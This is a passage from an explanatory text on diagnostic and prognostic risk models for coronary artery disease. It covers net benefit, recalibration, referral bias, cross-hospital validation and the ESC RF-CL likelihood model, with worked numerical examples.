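net benefit = (true positives / n) − (false positives / n) × pt / (1 − pt)

Here n is the number of patients and pt is the threshold probability. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* explains the weight with the example of a man who would accept a prostate biopsy only if his risk of cancer were 20% or more, and infers that he considers a missed cancer four times as harmful as an unnecessary biopsy. At exactly 20% he is indifferent, so a 20% chance of avoiding a missed cancer must balance an 80% chance of an unnecessary biopsy. The biopsy's harm is then 0.2 / 0.8, or a quarter, of the harm of missing the cancer, and the formula gives a false positive that weight.

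At a threshold of 0.5 the weight is 1, and net benefit follows directly from accuracy. Write TP, FP and TN for the numbers of true positives, false positives and true negatives. The patients without disease number TN + FP, so:

accuracy − share without disease = (TP + TN)/n − (TN + FP)/n = (TP − FP)/n = net benefit

In Budapest the Detrano algorithm's net benefit is therefore 0.77 − 0.62 = 0.15. Calling everyone healthy produces no true or false positives and scores 0. Calling everyone diseased scores 0.38 − 0.62 = −0.24. The algorithm's gain over the better of these two rules is 0.15, equivalent to finding 15 more sick patients per 100 with no false alarms. In Long Beach it scores 0.54 against 0.50 for calling everyone diseased, a gain of 0.04. In Switzerland the algorithm and calling everyone diseased both score 0.62.

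The share of patients classified correctly can be converted to net benefit only at a threshold of 0.5. At 0.4 a false positive has two thirds the weight of a true positive, and at 0.6 it has one and a half times the weight, so at those thresholds a reader needs the numbers of true and false positives separately.

A threshold of 0.5 also fits few decisions about chest pain. A doctor who orders a CT scan for anyone whose risk is above 15% treats a missed case as nearly six times as bad as an unnecessary scan. At that threshold, an algorithm is useful only if it puts a fair number of patients below 15%, which is hard where four in five have the disease. In *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019) recommend plotting net benefit over the whole range of thresholds that reasonable doctors and patients might choose. *Performance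 evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) also recommends these decision curves, along with a plot of predicted against observed risk.

Detrano and colleagues concluded that their probabilities were reliable and clinically useful for patients with chest pain where the prevalence of disease is intermediate. The Budapest figures support the claim of usefulness, but "reliable" is generous for an average error of 10 points. Budapest was also the only one of the three groups with an intermediate prevalence.

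### When the share of sick patients changes

The simplest reason a score can go wrong in a new hospital is that a different share of patients there have the disease. Suppose CAD produces the same symptoms and test results everywhere, and hospitals differ only in what share of their patients have it. The pre-test odds are 0.85 in Cleveland, where 46% of patients have CAD, and 0.61 in Budapest, where 38% do. A Budapest patient's odds should then be 28% lower than those of a Cleveland patient with identical results, but the published constant is based on the Cleveland odds.

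van Amsterdam (2024), in *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix*, turns this into a general rule. Case mix is the make-up of the group of patients a doctor sees. A diagnostic model usually reasons backwards, from effects such as pain to their cause, the disease. If only the frequency of the cause changes, the model ranks patients as well as before but its probabilities are off. Prognostic models usually reason forwards, from causes such as smoking to a later event, and there the opposite holds: the probabilities stay right and the AUC moves.

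A simulation shows how much a patient's probability of disease depends on how common the disease is. A test result averages 0 in healthy people and 1 in sick people, with the same spread in both groups. A patient with a result of 1 has a 29% probability of disease where 20% of patients are sick, and 62% where half are. The AUC is 0.76 in both settings.

Van Amsterdam checked the theory against 1,170 published validations of 342 cardiovascular models, and the AUCs of prognostic models did vary more than those of diagnostic models. But only 16 of the validations concerned diagnostic models, so the part of the theory that applies to the Detrano algorithm has had little testing. The algorithm also combines two kinds of predictor, since age, sex and cholesterol come before the disease, while pain and test results come from it.

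Long Beach doesn't fit the simple story anyway. With 75% of its patients diseased, far more than in Cleveland, the algorithm should have given probabilities that were too low, and they were too high. A rough calculation shows by how much. Assume that in Cleveland the formula gave patients with CAD an average of 73% and the others 23%, which is consistent with the overall 46%. If only the share of sick patients had changed, the averages elsewhere would have been:

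| Hospitals | With CAD | Expected average prediction | Actual average prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budapest | 38% | 42% | 48% |
| Long Beach | 75% | 60% | 80% |
| Zurich and Basel | 81% | 64% | 74% |

The 73% and 23% are guesses, but the expected figure for Long Beach is below 75% for any imperfect formula. At all three places, the actual predictions were higher than the share of patients with disease can explain. Something else differed, perhaps how doctors recorded the same findings or how they chose patients for the angiogram.

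The set of tests also differed. The public files contain almost no fluoroscopy results from the three other groups, which suggests that the 1989 evaluation mostly used the smaller of the 352 formulas and provides little evidence about the full one.

### Referral bias

Doctors send patients for angiography partly because of their test results, so studies that use angiography to establish the correct diagnosis include a selected group of patients. The resulting distortion is called referral bias or verification bias. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review that found it in 31 of 33 diagnostic studies of CAD. The paper gives the exercise test as an example, because patients with a positive result usually go on to angiography and those with a negative result mostly do not.

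In a hypothetical group of 1,000 people, 300 have CAD. A test for CAD has a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 80%. Doctors order angiography for 80% of the people who test positive and 10% of those who test negative.

| | All 1,000 people | Sent for angiography |
|---|---|---|
| CAD, positive test | 180 | 144 |
| CAD, negative test | 120 | 12 |
| No CAD, positive test | 140 | 112 |
| No CAD, negative test | 560 | 56 |

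A researcher who sees only the second column calculates a sensitivity of 144/156, or 92%, and a specificity of 56/168, or 33%. These figures make the test look much better at detecting disease than it is, and much worse at identifying patients without disease.

The sensitivity can be corrected if referral depended only on the test result. Of the referred patients with a negative test, 12 of 68 had CAD. Applying that share to all 680 people with a negative test gives 120 missed cases and recovers the true sensitivity of 60%. However, the estimate of 120 is based on only 12 patients. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies* gives an example from cervical screening in which a corrected sensitivity of 100% was based on no missed cases, and a single missed case would have reduced it to 70%.

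In the same paper's cardiac example, 14,273 patients had a SPECT scan, the modern form of the thallium scan, and 1,853 (13%) of them went on to angiography. The corrected sensitivity was 65%. An earlier pooled analysis that kept the biased studies had put it at 88%, and *Diagnostic performance of stress myocardial perfusion imaging for coronary artery disease* found 83% after excluding them. A doctor would interpret a scan result quite differently depending on which figure they used, though the scans and the patients differed too. Researchers can limit the problem by giving every patient the non-invasive test before the angiogram, as *The effectiveness of coronary computed tomography angiography and functional testing* did, but this still leaves out people who were never referred.

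The simplest form of the bias does not affect logistic regression. In both columns of the table, 56% of people with a positive test and 18% of those with a negative test have CAD. A regression estimates these shares, so a formula fitted to the referred patients would be right for all 1,000. CADENZA is more vulnerable to the bias because it uses sensitivity and specificity.

The formula gives inaccurate probabilities when doctors refer patients for angiography based on information it leaves out. Suppose 100 men have identical recorded results and 40 of them have CAD. A cardiologist notices something the record does not include, such as how grey a man looked on the treadmill, and refers 30 of the 40 men with CAD and 20 of the 60 without. CAD would then appear in 60% of the 50 angiograms. A formula fitted to those angiograms would give every man with these results a 60% probability of CAD instead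 of 40%, and would overestimate the probability at hospitals where doctors refer more freely or notice less.

The surprisingly high share of CAD among Cleveland's pain-free patients probably came from such referrals. Pattabhi found the same pattern at the other three sites, but the groups there are very small, the smallest with four patients.

### Repairing the probabilities

A hospital can keep the weights of a published formula and correct only its probabilities, a process called recalibration. The usual form replaces the formula's log odds z with

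new z = a + b × z

The number a shifts everyone's odds by the same factor. It corrects a difference between the average prediction and the overall rate of disease, a comparison that *Perioperative risk scores* calls calibration-in-the-large. The number b, the calibration slope, spreads the predictions apart or pulls them closer together. A slope below 1 means that the original predictions were too extreme, for instance close to 100% for a group in which 75% have the disease. Overfitting typically produces a slope below 1, because some of the original weights reflect chance patterns that do not recur in new patients.

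For Budapest, with b left at 1, a first guess at a comes from the two averages:

ln(0.38 / 0.62) − ln(0.48 / 0.52) = −0.49 + 0.08 = −0.41

This is too small a shift. Moving z by a fixed amount changes a probability near 50% a lot and a probability near 5% or 95% very little, and a useful formula puts many patients near the ends. Five invented fifths with an average of 48% show the difference:

| Fifth | Original prediction | Shift of −0.41 | Shift of −0.62 |
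|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 10% | 7% | 6% |
| Second | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Third | 45% | 35% | 31% |
| Fourth | 70% | 61% | 56% |
| Highest | 90% | 86% | 83% |
| Average | 48% | 41% | 38% |

The real shift for Budapest was therefore probably between −0.4 and −0.7, depending on how widely the predictions were spread. A shift of −0.62 cuts every patient's odds of disease by nearly half, so a prediction of 60% becomes 45%. The AUC stays the same because the order of the patients does not change, but some classifications do. A threshold of 50% on the corrected scale corresponds to about 65% on the original scale. Patients originally given between 50% and 65% were more likely healthy than sick, but the 1989 accuracy calculation used a threshold of 50% and so counted them all as diseased. The 77% accuracy in Budapest therefore probably understates what the formula could achieve there with this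 single correction.

*External validation and updating of NTCP models for radiation pneumonitis* shows these steps on real patients. The researchers tested a published model that predicts lung inflammation after radiotherapy and found that it understated the odds about sixfold. Adjusting the intercept corrected the average prediction but left the slope wrong. Adjusting both brought the predictions into line with the observed rates. Neither step improved the ranking of patients by risk, because these adjustments don't change the order of the predictions.

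Sometimes the individual weights are wrong for the new hospital. If typical angina means different things in Cleveland and Budapest records, shifting or stretching all the predictions together won't help, and the hospital has to re-estimate the weights. *Transparent reporting of multivariable prediction models developed or validated using clustered data* gives inconsistent errors across the range of predictions as the sign to look for. It also repeats the advice to measure a model's performance in the new setting before changing it.

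Re-estimating the algorithm's 13 weights takes far more patients than adjusting only its intercept. Budapest had about 160 patients with CAD, slightly more than the 139 used to develop the original algorithm, so it could have supported its own formula. The Swiss group had fewer than 30 patients without CAD, too few to re-estimate the weights.

All these repairs rely on patients who had angiography at the new hospital. They fit the formula to the people that hospital's doctors refer, so its estimates may still be too high for a patient in general practice.

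### Holding out whole hospitals

Researchers with data from a single hospital usually estimate a model's performance by cross-validation, splitting the patients at random and rotating the test group, as Pattabhi did with the Cleveland records. This estimates how well the model would do on more patients from the same hospital. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Model validation in machine learning*, state the general principle that whatever will be new when doctors use the model must also be new in the test. Repeating a random split a hundred times makes the estimate more stable, but it still measures performance only at the original hospital.

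When data come from several hospitals, researchers can fit the model on all but one, test it on the one left out, and repeat this for each hospital. They then fit the final model on all the patients. The guidance paper *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)* recommends this over setting aside some hospitals for a single test, because it uses all the data and shows how much performance varies between hospitals.

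In *Empirical investigation of multi-source cross-validation in clinical ECG classification*, Leinonen, Wong and colleagues (2024) measured how much random splits overstate a model's performance. They used 103,438 ECGs from five sources in China, the United States and Europe, and trained four kinds of model, two of them neural networks, to recognise 17 findings. Each source in turn served as the new hospital. The researchers estimated performance from the other four sources, once with random splits and once leaving out a source at a time, then compared both estimates with the AUC on the new source.

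| Model | Error of random splits | Error of leaving out a source |
|---|---|---|
| Residual neural network | +0.11 | −0.01 |
| Transformer neural network | +0.04 | −0.03 |
| Logistic regression | +0.05 | 0.00 |
| XGBoost (many small decision trees) | +0.07 | 0.00 |

These are average errors in the AUC, with a plus sign where the estimate was too optimistic. Even though the random splits included four sources, they overstated the result for a fifth every time. Leaving out a source removed nearly all of the bias on average, but single estimates could still be well off, typically by 0.14 for the residual network. Baygin and colleagues warn that the method is very uncertain when there are few centres, and here there were only five.

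Diagnostic models can lose accuracy even between nearby hospitals. *Pathogen prevalence, feature composition and cross-centre generalisability of machine learning diagnostic models* covers seven hospitals in one Chinese province that shared a protocol and a laboratory workflow for respiratory infections. The AUC fell from 0.770 in the ordinary internal test to 0.684 with each hospital held out. In *Stage-driven mortality and clinical risk stratification among lung cancer patients*, the AUC of a simple logistic model for deaths from lung cancer at four hospitals in Dhaka fell much less, from 0.769 on the patients used to develop it to 0.753. The smaller drop may not be due to the simple model, because the two studies differ in nearly everything else as well.

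In a 2019 contest to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, teams trained models on data from 40,336 patients at two hospitals, and the organisers tested them on 24,819 patients from a third. The winning team's model had an AUC of 0.868 in cross-validation, but at the third hospital the models from all five leading teams scored below zero on the contest's measure of clinical usefulness.

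*Translational maturity of artificial intelligence-enabled electrocardiography varies across cardiovascular diseases* sets out an order for such tests, starting with new patients at the same hospital, then later patients, another institution, several centres and finally other countries. Detrano's group went straight to testing in other countries in 1989, while many later studies of the same Cleveland patients have stopped at the first step.

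### A transformer against logistic regression

One of those later studies reported 96% accuracy on the Cleveland data for a transformer, the type of neural network behind modern language models. Wolfrath, Wolfrath and colleagues (2024), in *Stronger Baseline Models*, rebuilt the transformer as closely as they could from the published description and compared it with a logistic regression. The transformer reached 90% accuracy on the Cleveland test patients and the regression 87%. The test set was a tenth of the 303 patients, so the transformer diagnosed only one more patient correctly.

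They then applied the same models, still trained on Cleveland, to patients from other sites:

| On patients from other sites | Transformer | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 70% | 74% |
| Sensitivity | 65% | 81% |
| Specificity | 79% | 64% |
| AUC | 0.77 | 0.80 |

Both models lost accuracy, but the transformer lost more and became the less accurate of the two. Wolfrath and colleagues think it had fitted noise or features specific to the Cleveland data. That is likely with so few patients. However, the AUCs are close, and a different threshold would change the balance of sensitivity and specificity for either model.

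There is a doubt about which patients these were. Wolfrath and colleagues describe a file of 1,025 rows from four sites on the data-sharing website Kaggle, whereas Pattabhi found that the Kaggle file of that size holds only 302 different Cleveland patients, many of them repeated. If the outside patients had been Cleveland patients again, the comparison would be worthless. The published figures allow a check. Accuracy is an average of sensitivity and specificity, weighted by the share p of patients with the disease, so for the logistic regression:

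0.74 = 0.81 × p + 0.64 × (1 − p), which gives p ≈ 0.59

The transformer's figures give 0.64. Both estimates are imprecise because of rounding, but together they put the share of test patients with CAD between about 57% and 65%. In the public files from Budapest, Switzerland and Long Beach combined, 60% of patients have CAD, compared with 46% in Cleveland. So the test patients almost certainly came from the other hospitals, and the description of the file is probably wrong.

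## Updating scores as patients change

A score that fits one hospital's patients can stop fitting them over time. Doctors in the 2010s sent many people for heart tests whom earlier doctors would have sent home. Diamond and Forrester's 1979 table, compiled from earlier patients, therefore gave many of them far too high a probability of CAD. European cardiologists have replaced the table three times since 2011. Each replacement lowered the probabilities, and the latest also uses more information about the patient.

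### The 1979 table in modern clinics

Feger, Ibes and colleagues (2020), in *Clinical pre-test probability for obstructive coronary artery disease*, compared the 1979 table and its 2011 update with what doctors found in 1,440 patients with stable chest pain. The patients came from 25 hospitals in 16 European countries between 2014 and 2017, in the pilot study for the DISCHARGE trial. Their doctors had already referred about half for invasive angiography and the rest for CT angiography.

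| Patients | With CAD | Predicted by 1979 table | Predicted by 2011 update |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,440 | 31.7% | 58.9% | 47.3% |
| 715 sent for invasive angiography | 45% | 65% | 53% |
| 725 sent for CT angiography | 19% | 51% | 43% |

The predictions in the first row seem to be medians. Using averages calculated from the two groups (58% and 48%) instead would make no practical difference.

In Andreotti and colleagues, critics of the current European model suggest that the probabilities fell because people smoke less, doctors treat high blood pressure earlier, and patients with mild discomfort are more willing to see a doctor. CT angiography also widened the group being tested, since doctors will order a scan for patients they would never have sent for catheterization. The decline applies to people who come to a clinic with chest pain, and part of it reflects changes in who comes, but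 CAD has become more common in the population as a whole because people who have it live longer.

In 2011, Genders, Steyerberg and colleagues updated the 1979 model in *A clinical prediction rule for the diagnosis of coronary artery disease*. They tested the model on patients from 14 hospitals and found that it overestimated CAD, especially in women. They then re-estimated the effects of age, sex and type of pain, and extended the model to people aged 70 and over. All their patients had gone for invasive angiography, which helps explain the table above. In DISCHARGE, the odds implied by the update's average prediction were about 1.4 times too high for patients sent for invasive angiography and about 3.3 times too high for those sent for CT, so no single correction to the constant could have fixed both groups.

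At a threshold of 50%, the update classified patients without CAD more accurately and patients with CAD less accurately. Of the 984 patients without CAD, it moved 266 from above the threshold to below it and 41 the other way, a net gain of 225, or 22.9%. Of the 456 with CAD, it moved 79 below the threshold and 23 above it, a net loss of 56, or 12.3%. Feger and colleagues report the difference between these two percentages, 0.106, as the "net reclassification index". The index weights the two groups equally, regardless of their size or the harm of each kind of error, so the two percentages are more useful separately. Lowering every probability would produce the same pattern of gains and losses. However, the update also ranked patients slightly better, with an AUC of 0.73 against 0.70.

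A score can also get worse at ranking patients. He, Liu and colleagues (2017) reviewed 12 diagnostic models in *Diagnostic models of the pre-test probability of stable coronary artery disease* and found that the AUCs of repeatedly tested models had fallen from 0.87 to 0.63. They attribute the decline mainly to the change from patients who had invasive angiography to patients who had CT. Patients referred for CT are more alike, which makes them harder for any score to rank.

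### The 2019 tables

In 2019 the European Society of Cardiology adopted a new table that kept the three inputs of the 1979 table but took its figures from three more recent studies, two of which used CT angiography to establish the diagnosis. The new probabilities were much lower. A man in his fifties with atypical angina had a 59% probability of CAD in the 1979 table and 17% in the new one.

Even the 2019 table overestimated CAD in many clinics. Winther, Schmidt and colleagues (2020), in *Incorporating Coronary Calcification Into Pre-Test Assessment*, applied it to Danish and North American patients. It predicted CAD in 15.4%, but only about 9–10% had it. The 2019 guideline also recommended that doctors consider risk factors such as smoking and diabetes, but gave no way to calculate their effect. Winther and colleagues developed the RF-CL model to calculate it.

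### How the RF-CL model works

The researchers used the records of 41,177 people with symptoms but no known CAD who had their first coronary CT scan at one of 13 hospitals in western Denmark between 2008 and 2017. They counted a patient as having obstructive CAD if an invasive angiogram within 120 days of the scan showed a narrowing of at least 50%.

The model has four inputs:

- age
- sex
- a symptom score, with one point for each of the three features of typical angina (here the discomfort may also be in the neck, jaw, shoulder or arm, and relief must come within five minutes)
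- the number of risk factors out of five: a close relative with early CAD, past or present smoking, abnormal blood fats, high blood pressure and diabetes

Patients with one point or none form a single group, and those whose main symptom is breathlessness on exertion join the two-point group.

Winther and colleagues first used a machine learning program with more information, including body weight and kidney function. Only the five risk factors improved the ranking, and each raised the frequency of CAD by a similar amount, so they simply counted them. They sorted the counts into three groups (0–1, 2–3 and 4–5) and fitted a logistic regression, which performed about as well as the machine learning program.

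Doctors don't need the equation, because the researchers printed its results in a table of 90 cells, one for each combination of five age bands, two sexes, three symptom groups and three risk-factor groups. Each cell gives the probability at the middle of its age band, so a man of 53 gets the figure for a man of 55. When he turns 60, he gets the figure for a man of 65. Risk factors are also grouped, so a patient with two who develops a third keeps the same probability, but a fourth raises it.

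The researchers tested the model on 15,411 other patients. Its AUC was 0.75, compared with 0.72 for the 2019 table. The model's supporters in Andreotti and colleagues report 0.78 and 0.76 for the same comparison. The larger change was in the number of patients with an estimated probability of disease at or below 5%, who can usually skip further testing.

| Model | Patients at or below 5% | CAD among them | Share of all CAD cases among them |
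|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 table | 11% | 2.2% | 2.4% |
| RF-CL | 38% | 3.0% | 11.3% |
| RF-CL with calcium score | 54% | 1.6% | 8.5% |

The RF-CL model placed 4,211 more patients in this group than the 2019 table did, and about 140 of them had CAD. So about one in 30 of the extra patients who could skip a test had a narrowing that the test might have found. That fits a policy of accepting a 5% chance of CAD, but sensitivity still fell from about 98% to 89%.

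This test is less demanding than the number of patients suggests, for two reasons. First, about three in five came from the same Danish registry as the original patients, though from later years, and the ranking was weaker in the other two groups, a Danish trial and a North American one. Second, the 2019 table overestimated CAD, so lowering all its figures would also have moved many patients below 5%, and the whole change cannot be attributed to the risk factors.

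### The calcium score

Calcium collects in artery walls as fatty deposits age. A quick CT scan without dye measures it and gives a score that starts at 0 and can exceed 1,000. Nearly half the Danish patients scored 0. Adding the calcium score to the RF-CL model raised the AUC from 0.75 to 0.85, a much larger gain than the risk factors had given. A score of 400 or more can raise a patient's estimated probability of disease above 50% or even 85%, levels that the basic RF-CL table never reaches.

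However, the scan detects only calcified deposits. In a study that Hirsch and colleagues cite, 58% of patients under 40 who had obstructive CAD scored 0, compared with 9% of those in their sixties. A score of 0 is therefore less reassuring for a young patient. Even if every healthy person under 40 scored 0, the likelihood ratio of that result would be 0.58 / 1 = 0.58, which would lower a 10% probability of obstructive CAD only to 6%, still above the threshold for skipping further tests. If half of healthy people in their sixties score 0, the ratio for that age group is 0.09 / 0.5 = 0.18, and a 10% probability falls to 2%.

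The combined model applies the same adjustment at every age, and Winther and colleagues found that it underestimated CAD in people under 50 and overestimated it in those over 70. Hirsch and colleagues, writing for the Dutch cardiology society, support using the calcium score in patients with a 5% to 15% probability of CAD. They also advise doctors to consider further tests for younger patients whose symptoms persist without another explanation, even after a score of 0.

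### How many patients can skip a test

The European Society of Cardiology promotes the new model by saying it puts around half of patients at or below a 5% likelihood of disease, against 19% with the 2019 table. *External validation of novel clinical likelihood models* (Rasmussen, Williams and colleagues, 2023) reports the same 19% in a Scottish group of 1,585 patients. But in that group the RF-CL model alone placed 41% at or below 5%, and adding the calcium score raised the share to 52%. "Around half" is therefore about right if every patient has had a calcium scan, but somewhat high if doctors rely only on the questions they can ask in a consultation.

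The shares varied in later studies. *Impact of using the 2024 ESC Guideline-recommended method for estimating the likelihood* (Barbosa Sousa, Lima and colleagues, 2025) covers patients having CT angiography in Lisbon. *Evaluation of the 2024 European Society of Cardiology risk-factor and calcium score-weighted* (Frey, Otto and colleagues, 2025) covers Swiss patients referred for a PET scan, which uses a radioactive tracer to map blood flow in the heart muscle.

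| Patients | 2019 table | RF-CL | RF-CL with calcium score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark and North America, 15,411 | 11% | 38% | 54% |
| Scotland, 1,585 | 19% | 41% | 52% |
| Lisbon, 1,595 | 11% | 36% | 52% |
| Switzerland, 1,792 | not given | 22% | 35% |

The Lisbon figure of 52% assumes that only patients with an estimated probability of 5% to 15% get calcium scans, as the guideline suggests. The scans moved 255 patients to 5% or below, and four of them had obstructive CAD. The Swiss shares are lower, probably because doctors had already chosen these patients for an advanced test.

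Guidelines differ on whether to test patients with a low probability of coronary artery disease. Under the 2021 American chest pain guideline, doctors estimate the probability from age, sex and symptoms, and can usually defer testing at 15% or below, though a calcium scan or an exercise ECG is an option. A patient at 10% could go home without a test in the United States but have a calcium scan in Europe. Rasmussen and colleagues note that neither the American nor the European guideline recommends testing at 5% or below.

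### The 53-year-old man, argued twice

In March 2026 the *European Heart Journal* published a debate about the RF-CL model that centred on the 53-year-old man. He scores two points for his symptoms and has four of the five risk factors. The model's estimate for him is 17%, the same as in the 2019 table. With fewer risk factors, his estimate would be lower.

The three supporters are Simon Winther, who led the development of the model, and Felicita Andreotti and Christiaan Vrints, who co-wrote the 2024 guideline. They raise the man's 17% to 30–40% because of his abnormal exercise ECG. They call this adjustment semi-quantitative and do not calculate it. It implies a likelihood ratio between 2.1 and 3.3, whereas the pooled ratio of about 1.5 gave only 24%. A deep dip in the trace could justify a larger increase, but the case describes only a dip at moderate effort.

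The critics, led by Alexander Jobs and Holger Thiele of the Leipzig Heart Center, leave out the ECG and calculate the effect of the two scans. A positive CT angiogram takes the man from 17% to 48%, and a positive stress ultrasound takes him to 81%. Working backwards, each result multiplies his odds by about 4.5:

After CT: 0.205 × 4.5 = 0.92, a probability of 48%

After the stress ultrasound: 0.92 × 4.6 = 4.3, a probability of 81%

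He is now just short of the guideline's 85% threshold for invasive angiography. Including the ECG, even at a ratio of 1.5, changes that:

0.205 × 1.5 × 4.5 × 4.6 = 6.4, a probability of 86%

So the outcome would depend on the weakest of his three tests, for which the guideline gives no number. The critics also point out that the tests are not independent, because a doctor who knows that the CT showed a narrowing in the artery at the front of the heart will look harder at the front wall during the ultrasound. The true figure is therefore probably lower than either calculation gives.

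The supporters reply that the 85% threshold does not apply here because it refers to the probability before any imaging, adjusted for findings the doctor already has. After imaging, they say, the decision should depend on the severity of the findings. A narrowing of at least 70% near the start of that artery would justify early angiography, as would weak movement in three segments of the heart wall. The man has a narrowing of 50–69% further along and two weak segments, so they would treat him with drugs and consider angiography if his symptoms persisted. The critics think that reasonable too, but they would also defend sending him straight to angiography, since all the numbers are uncertain and the 85% threshold is arbitrary.

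The two sides mostly agree about the man, and the critics support the model as a first step. They object to the next step, which adjusts the estimate for findings known as enrichment factors, such as an abnormal resting or exercise ECG, a weak left ventricle, irregular heartbeats and calcium seen on an earlier chest scan. The guideline lists these factors but does not weight them or define them precisely. Some may even make CAD less likely, such as a left ventricle that is weak all over in a patient with atrial fibrillation, a type of irregular heartbeat.

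A web calculator that circulated on social media filled this gap badly. It raised a patient's estimated probability of disease above 85% as soon as the user ticked any enrichment factor. For the 53-year-old, that jump would need a likelihood ratio of about 28, far higher than an exercise ECG with ordinary ST-segment depression provides.

The RF-CL model's upper limit of 45% is a related problem. The Danish registry included only patients referred for CT, so it left out those with the most worrying symptoms, who went straight to invasive angiography. The 1979 table overestimated probabilities because of how doctors had selected its patients, and the RF-CL model may underestimate them for patients like those its registry left out. The model's supporters correctly answer that doctors can go beyond 45% by using the calcium score and their own judgement, but nobody has validated that judgement.

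The model has been tested far more than most of its predecessors, in European, North American and Asian patients. It also spares many people a scan, but a finding by its supporters complicates this advantage. Among more than 13,000 participants in two large trials, those with an estimated probability between 5% and 15% had about a third fewer deaths and heart attacks if they started with CT angiography rather than usual care. The confidence interval was wide (3% to 53% fewer), and the result comes from a subgroup. If it holds up, the benefit probably comes from finding early deposits and prescribing statins, and a probability of obstructive CAD does not measure that benefit. Two trials of deferring tests based on the model are under way.

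### Which disease the model predicts

Barbosa Sousa and colleagues found that the 2019 table overestimated CAD by 18.0% in Lisbon and that the RF-CL model underestimated it by 19.4%. These must be relative errors, because only 14.2% of the patients had CAD, so the average predictions were about 17% and 11%. The RF-CL model ranked patients only slightly better, with an AUC of 0.76 against 0.74. On this evidence, the two models differ mainly in the direction of their errors, which are similar in size.

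Differences in how CAD was defined explain much of the error. In Lisbon, a narrowing of 50% on CT counted as disease unless a later test contradicted it, and CT tends to make narrowings look worse than they are. The model was trained on Danish patients to predict obstructions confirmed by invasive angiogram. About 21% of those patients had a suspected obstruction on CT, but only about 9% had a confirmed one. Some patients with suspicious scans never had an angiogram and so counted as healthy.

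In the Scottish study, Rasmussen and colleagues found a narrowing of more than 70% on CT in 24.4% of patients, more than the RF-CL model predicted. But only 5.7% of patients had a stent or bypass operation within 120 days, fewer than the model predicted. A doctor who orders a CT scan for a patient the model puts at 10% should expect a positive result more often than one time in ten.

One remedy is to fit a separate model for each definition. *Clinical likelihood models calibrated against observed obstructive coronary artery disease* (2025) used data from 38,269 patients to build models that predict narrowings seen on CT. Among 28,340 other patients, 22.7% had such a narrowing. The 2019-style table underestimated this rate, and the new models predicted it more accurately, with AUCs of 0.74 without the calcium score and 0.87 with it. A hospital would then have two probabilities for the same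 patient, one for a positive scan and one for a confirmed narrowing, and would need to state which one it was reporting.

The RF-CL model also does not estimate ischaemia, a shortage of blood in the heart muscle, in patients whose large arteries are open. Frey and colleagues measured ischaemia directly with PET. The best of their three ways of combining the model with the calcium score would have cut radiation by 28.7% while still sending for a scan 93.2% of patients with any ischaemia and 97.0% of those with ischaemia in at least a tenth of the heart muscle. This combination therefore does reasonably well at keeping patients with ischaemia in testing, at least among people whom doctors already considered suitable for PET.

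### Women, men and different regions

Under the RF-CL model, far fewer women than men qualify for tests. *Whole heart atherosclerosis volume and risk for major adverse cardiovascular events* grouped 6,061 patients in the CONFIRM2 study by RF-CL probability. Of the 3,118 women, 53% had a probability of 5% or less and 6% had one above 15%, compared with 17% and 39% of the 2,943 men.

This may be right for obstructive CAD, which is less common in women than in men of the same age. Winther and colleagues found that the model's probabilities were about as accurate for women as for men. But ischaemia without an obstruction is more common in women. *New Risk Factor-Weighted Clinical Likelihood (RF-CL) in Diagnosis of Chronic Coronary Syndrome* (Nurutdinov, Akselrod and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that it affects about 60% of women with stable angina and 30% of men. A woman at 4% is unlikely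 to have a narrowed artery, but her pain can still come from her heart. If doctors treat a low score as the chance of heart disease in general, the model's omission of small-vessel disease harms women more than men.

Nurutdinov and colleagues tested the model on 222 patients in Moscow. It predicted a positive stress test with an AUC of 0.72 in the 100 men and 0.48 in the 122 women, which is no better than chance. Few women had a positive test, so the figure for women is very uncertain, and the model was not built to predict stress test results. The AUC for all patients was 0.74, higher than for either sex alone. This can happen because the model gives men higher probabilities and men had positive tests more often, so part of its apparent skill comes from telling men from women. Researchers who report only the AUC for all patients would miss this.

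The evidence is uneven across regions. In the North American trial, Winther and colleagues found an AUC of 0.71, plus or minus about 0.06, among 648 non-white patients. In later tests, some with Asian patients, the AUC ranged from 0.73 to 0.87, with the highest values from models that included the calcium score. In *Global longitudinal strain in the prediction of significant coronary artery disease*, all patients had a high probability under the 2019 model, but only 51.9% had obstructive CAD on angiography. Its authors knew of no validation of these models in sub-Saharan populations. A hospital there would first have to compare the predictions with its own angiograms.

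New inputs may eventually change the model again. *Diagnostic performance of the ECG-SMART AI score* compared a program that reads the resting ECG with the RF-CL model in 199 patients having planned angiography. The AUC was 0.78 for the ECG model and 0.74 for RF-CL, with widely overlapping confidence intervals, and combining the two models raised the AUC only to 0.79. A resting ECG costs little and most of these patients already have one, so the idea deserves a larger test.

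### Scores that predict future heart attacks

Researchers sometimes mistake the RF-CL model for a forecast. *Preliminary exploration of the value of pericoronary adipose tissue radiomics* treats its result as the ten-year risk of a heart attack or cardiovascular death, and classes patients above 15% as high-risk. The model is diagnostic, so a result of 15% means a 15% chance of a narrowing, not of a heart attack. Its probabilities are still related to later events. Among 45,000 patients described by the supporters in Andreotti and colleagues, 0.8% of those with a probability of 5% or less had a non-fatal heart attack within five years, compared with 7.0% of those above 50%.

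Prognostic scores, which doctors use mainly for people without symptoms, have gone through their own series of replacements.

| Score | What it predicts over ten years | Main reason for replacing it |
|---|---|---|
| Framingham, 1998 | Coronary heart disease | Mostly white residents of one American town; no strokes |
| SCORE, 2003 | Death from cardiovascular disease | No heart attacks or strokes that people survive |
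| Pooled cohort equations, 2013 | Heart attack, coronary death or stroke | Too high for recent patients; race as an input |
| SCORE2, 2021 | Heart attack, stroke or cardiovascular death | Current European score |
| PREVENT, 2023 | Heart attack, stroke and heart failure | Current American score |

The Framingham score came from a study that has followed residents of Framingham, Massachusetts, since 1948. It uses age, sex, cholesterol, blood pressure, smoking and, in the first version, diabetes. In 2002 an American expert panel narrowed the outcome to heart attack and coronary death, and in 2008 the Framingham researchers published a broader version that added stroke, heart failure and disease of the leg arteries. A person's estimated risk could change between versions simply because the list of events grew. Later studies found that the score overestimated or underestimated risk in several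 other populations.

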